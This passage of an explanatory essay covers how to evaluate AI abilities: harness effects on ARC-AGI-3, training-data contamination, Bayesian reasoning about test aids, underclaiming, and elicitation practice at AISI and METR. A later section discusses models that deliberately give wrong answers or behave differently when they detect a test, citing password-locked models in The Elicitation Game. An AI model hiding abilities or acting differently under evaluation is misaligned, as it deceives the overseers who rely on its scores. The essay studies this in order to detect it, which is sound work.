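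Every score on these games measures a model together with software, because the model needs software to show it the grid and carry out its actions. The Standard score measures a model together with its own notes. The Provider Adapter score measures a system that any customer could assemble from the company's features. A score with a hand-built harness also measures the skill of the people who built it.

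An advantage of the Standard harness is that everyone can see what it does. The Provider Adapter harness preserves reasoning that is "opaque" to ARC Prize, which therefore has less opportunity to check why a model succeeded. But using the same software for every model doesn't guarantee equal conditions, because one company's models may depend more than another's on features the software leaves out. Running every model in both harnesses would show whether a difference between two models appears in both, much as Bitterman recommended for rats and fish.

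Excluding harnesses doesn't rule out special preparation either, because a company can train the model for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a suspicious case from an earlier version of the benchmark, whose puzzles are grids of numbers that stand for colours. Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The foundation infers that Gemini 3's training data included many such puzzles.

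Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% on the games raises the same question. ARC Prize attributed the score to better reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. But Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This is consistent with training on similar games but doesn't prove it, since Witness may measure somewhat different skills.

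The rules have changed since the games came out. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* stated that the official leaderboard would not use a harness. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has recognised both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. Its testing policy now says the two answer different questions, so ARC Prize reports their results separately and labels each one. Models still get no extra tools, such as code execution, unless ARC Prize declares them. The policy also limits each run to $10,000, although every run in the table above cost more.

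Another part of the policy conflicts with the original paper. ARC Prize checks outside submissions for overfitting by comparing their scores on the public and semi-private games. It expects higher semi-private scores because it considers the public games harder, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as deliberately easier. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better than the policy. Until ARC Prize explains the discrepancy, it is hard to tell whether a higher public score means that a system has been tuned to the public games or just that those games are easier.

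## Choosing between a generous and a sceptical test

Testers can help a model with hints, worked examples, tools, room to reason, or memory settings like those that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Each aid lowers the risk of missing an ability the model has, but it can also raise the risk of crediting the model with one it lacks.

Two probabilities make this conflict exact. Let *s* be the probability that a model with the ability passes the test, and *f* the probability that a model without it passes anyway. If the tester begins by thinking the ability is as likely to be present as absent, Bayes' rule gives

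P(ability, after a pass) = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

P(ability, after a failure) = (1 − *s*) / [(1 − *s*) + (1 − *f*)]

These invented figures show what different aids might do:

| Test | *s* | *f* | P(ability) after a pass | P(ability) after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Aid that gives part of the answer away | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Aid that only removes an obstacle | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

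An aid that hints at the answer makes a pass less convincing and a failure more convincing. If a model fails even with a hint, it probably can't do the task. An aid that only removes an obstacle makes both a pass and a failure more convincing, so it matters whether an aid helps subjects that lack the ability. The tester rarely knows *f*, so she can't tell from a higher score alone which kind of aid she has used.

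### Does one success prove an ability?

In July 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out, the writer Gwern (2020) reminded its users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model write answers. The blog post *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* makes the same claim. GPT-3 answered "two" when asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, but the post warns that a slightly different prompt can get much better results.

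Gwern's essay *GPT-3* gives some evidence. On a benchmark called Word in Context, GPT-3 had scored below chance, but better prompting raised its score above 70%. Its arithmetic also improved greatly when people put commas in long numbers. The essay compares GPT-3 to a child taking an IQ test, who could easily fail on purpose but would hardly get a top score by accident. The argument seems to be:

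1. A model that lacks an ability can't pass a test of it.
2. A model that has the ability can still fail, for example because of a bad prompt.
3. So a pass proves that the ability is present, but a failure doesn't prove that it is absent.

The evidence about GPT-3 supports the second premise well. The first premise is true only if *f* is zero, and it might not be. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, or repeat an answer that leaked into its training data or the prompt. The tester can also select for success, for instance by reporting only the best of many prompts.

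Selecting the best outputs affects what a test shows, even when a model is very unlikely to produce a good output by luck, as with a poem. Gwern estimated that he had to read three to five of GPT-3's poems to find one worth showing, compared with 50 to 100 for the largest GPT-2. The chosen poem shows that GPT-3 could sometimes write well, but not how often, and its quality partly reflects Gwern's taste in choosing it.

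The first premise is close to true for long answers to new questions, such as sums of random ten-digit numbers. Even then, one correct sum doesn't show that the model can add reliably. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) define an ability as reliable and non-coincidental success at relevant tasks under a range of conditions, so by their definition no single success could prove an ability.

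A failed test is at least slight evidence that a model lacks an ability, provided that models with the ability pass more often than models without it. People also tend to overlook this because a failure doesn't prove absence. Repeated failures are stronger evidence. A model that has the ability and passes with half of all reasonable prompts would fail ten independent ones only about once in 1,000 times. Ten prompts by the same tester may share a fault, though, so failing all of them is weaker evidence than failing ten independent ones.

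### Who has to prove what?

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that researchers have become too careless in how they report models' failures. He uses "underclaiming" to mean implying that the best systems are less capable than they are.

One of Bowman's examples concerns a 2017 method for altering reading-comprehension questions so that they fool models but not people. The best model in that study scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 on one altered set. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered set, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. He also sampled ten papers that analysed models at a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after summer 2019.

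He also objects to how researchers report scores on adversarial tests, which contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. That model will score zero on them however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Since people disagree about the right answers to some questions, a tester could build a set on which a careful person scores zero.

Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. If a company sees that its software for screening job applications works well, it has little reason to trust researchers who say such software understands nothing. It may then ignore their accurate warning that the software is biased. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems. He therefore proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test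 was designed to trick it or a similar model. He proposes no matching rule for successes, because researchers usually recheck those on each new generation of models but rarely recheck failures.

Ten papers are a small sample, and some failures do persist, as they did with the stories about transparent containers. But Bowman's rule only requires researchers to say which model failed, not to assume that newer models have improved.

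Ullman argues for the opposite caution, starting from a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind. He also chose not to provide a systematic set of altered stories, because future models could train on it and pass without anyone learning what they had understood.

A presumption like Ullman's is a low starting probability, which doesn't require a harder test. Suppose a sceptic starts at 5% instead of 50%. Her estimate should rise to about 49% after a pass on the fair test in the last row of the table, and to about 94% after a second, independent pass. If she also adds unrelated obstacles to the test, she will learn less about the ability from a failure.

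Ullman's presumption also doesn't justify claiming that a model lacks an ability. Bowman would hold the claim "this model can't track beliefs" to the same standard as the claim that it can. When the evidence supports neither, a researcher can report that nobody has shown the ability yet.

### How the costs change the decision

People often have to act before the evidence is conclusive. They should act as if a model has an ability when the probability *p* that it does satisfies

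*p* > (cost of wrongly crediting it) / (cost of wrongly crediting it + cost of missing it)

Suppose a model might be able to break into hospital networks, and missing this ability would do 99 times as much harm as taking needless precautions. The precautions are then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the model has the ability, is above 1%. Now suppose a pharmacy wants the model to check doses, and trusting a bad checker would do nine times as much harm as doing without a good one. The pharmacy should then use the model only if *p* is above 90%. If *p* were 30% for each ability, it would be right to take precautions against the model's hacking and wrong to let it check doses.

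### Looking for the strongest performance

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore advises testers to try to find the upper limit of what a model can do. They can give the model tools, prompt it to break a task into parts, pick the best of several answers it gives, or have copies of it criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

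The protocol also includes sceptical precautions: testers should establish a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent data leakage and report techniques that didn't help. They should also consider who might misuse the model, since a skilled group with plenty of computing power can get more out of it than an amateur can.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures one effect of better elicitation. For the best recent models, the time horizon on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit per task increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI concludes that a score is only a lower bound if it is still rising when the tokens run out. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, however, every model stopped improving within the usual limit.

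A generous test can give a model too much help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer, and in the other it showed whether the answer was right. They left multiple-choice questions out of one benchmark. With feedback on whether each answer was right, a model could have solved those questions by trying every option.

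Feedback is realistic in a test of hacking, because an intruder can usually see whether she has got in. It is less realistic for a difficult history question, where nobody tells the user that the first six answers were wrong. For questions like that, the score without feedback is better evidence of what a user would get.

More effort at elicitation doesn't guarantee a higher score either. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's default harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat the default for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat the default for GPT-5 in 14.5%, so neither difference was significant. The researcher who ran the comparison also corrected scoring code that had rejected right answers for containing extra spaces, and checked the runs for cheating.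 A tester can therefore guard against both missing an ability and wrongly crediting one.

### Relying on a model

The pharmacy needs to know how often the model is right when a busy pharmacist types a short question into the software the pharmacy will run. A score that required 50 million tokens or an expert's twentieth prompt is of little use to it. A score on questions written to trick the model is also of little use, unless customers are likely to try such tricks.

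Small error rates also add up over a longer job, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model got each prescription right 98% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of a day's 50 prescriptions right on only about 36% of days.

Buyers also have to consider cost, because they pay for the tokens a model uses. Someone looking only for dangerous abilities might ignore it. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the harness altered a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

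### Abilities that a model withholds

A model's answers might not reflect its best attempt under the test conditions, although we have assumed so far that they do. Training could produce a model that has an ability but deliberately gives wrong answers in some situations. A model might also detect signs that it is being tested and answer differently than it would in ordinary use. Its score, whether too low or too high, would then be a poor guide to how it ordinarily behaves.

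The usual aids for a model that lacks a skill don't address the problem when a model withholds its answer. A clearer question helps a model that has misunderstood, but a model that withholds its answer may already understand the question. Removing the signs of a test could change the behaviour of a model that responds to them, but it wouldn't give a model a skill it lacked.

A model that guesses on 20 two-option questions has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting two or fewer right, so a score that low suggests that something is steering it away from the right answers. The cause may be a shortcut rather than concealment, as when GPT-4 kept choosing the label on the transparent container. A model could also conceal an ability by scoring the same as if it were guessing.

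*The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out the ability without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training recovered the ability from the models that hid it best. A model may therefore have an ability even if it fails with many different prompts. Because these models were trained to hide abilities, the result doesn't show how often ordinary models do so.

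As with the pigeons, though, further training may teach the ability instead of revealing it. A tester can check for this by giving the same training to a similar model known to lack the ability. If only the model being tested succeeds after a little training, it probably had the ability already.

### A design that serves both purposes

A tester can learn what an aid does by running a standard prompt and an aided prompt on two sets of questions: a set that requires the ability, and a matched set on which the aid should make no difference.

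Suppose she wants to know whether a model can recognise nonsense. The standard prompt just asks the question. The aided prompt adds, "If a question makes no sense, say so." One set contains 100 nonsense questions, like the one about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen. The matched set contains 100 sensible ones, such as how many hours it takes to fly from Hawaii to Japan. Here are some invented results, with the percentage of right responses under the standard prompt and then the aided one:

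| Nonsense questions | Sensible questions | Average | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 85% | 95% → 94% | 52.5% → 89.5% | The model can recognise nonsense but wasn't saying so |
| 10% → 85% | 95% → 20% | 52.5% → 52.5% | The model now calls most questions nonsense |
| 10% → 12% | 95% → 95% | 52.5% → 53.5% | The ability is missing, hidden or blocked by something else |
| 88% → 89% | 95% → 95% | 91.5% → 92% | The model didn't need the aid |

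A tester who used only nonsense questions would report 85% for both of the top two rows and couldn't tell them apart. If scores on both sets of questions rose, the aid would probably be helping with something both sets require, such as reading the question carefully. If both scores fell, the aid would be adding a demand of its own. Small changes mean little, because a score of 85% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

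In the top row, a safety evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should use the aided score. A company that wants to rely on the model should use that score only if it can add the same sentence to every prompt. Otherwise, its customers will get the unaided performance of 10%. In the third row, the company can stop testing, but the safety evaluator should try other aids, a larger token limit and perhaps further training.

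The design also works for hacking tests. A tester could give the model a manual of known techniques and ask it to break into two copies of a system, one with its security hole repaired. The manual shouldn't help with the repaired copy. If the score on that copy goes up, the model may be cheating or may have found a hole the tester didn't know about.

### What to report

The tester should choose the aids and matched questions, and decide how to interpret each pattern, before she sees any results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them. For the design above, a useful report would include:

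- all four scores, with the number of questions and runs behind each
- the full text of both prompts, and how many others the tester tried
- the obstacle each aid was meant to remove, since Hu and Frank advise researchers to specify a test's auxiliary demands and whether they are trying to trick the model or reveal what it knows
- the model's version, and whether much better models were available at the time
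- the harness, tools and token limit, whether the model received feedback, and whether its score was still rising at the limit
- how the tester checked for leaked answers and cheating

These details matter most when the tester finds no sign of a dangerous ability. People may drop their precautions if they are told only that the model can't do something. Reporting that it failed in 50 attempts with 2.5 million tokens each shows them how hard the tester looked and what an attacker with more money could still try.
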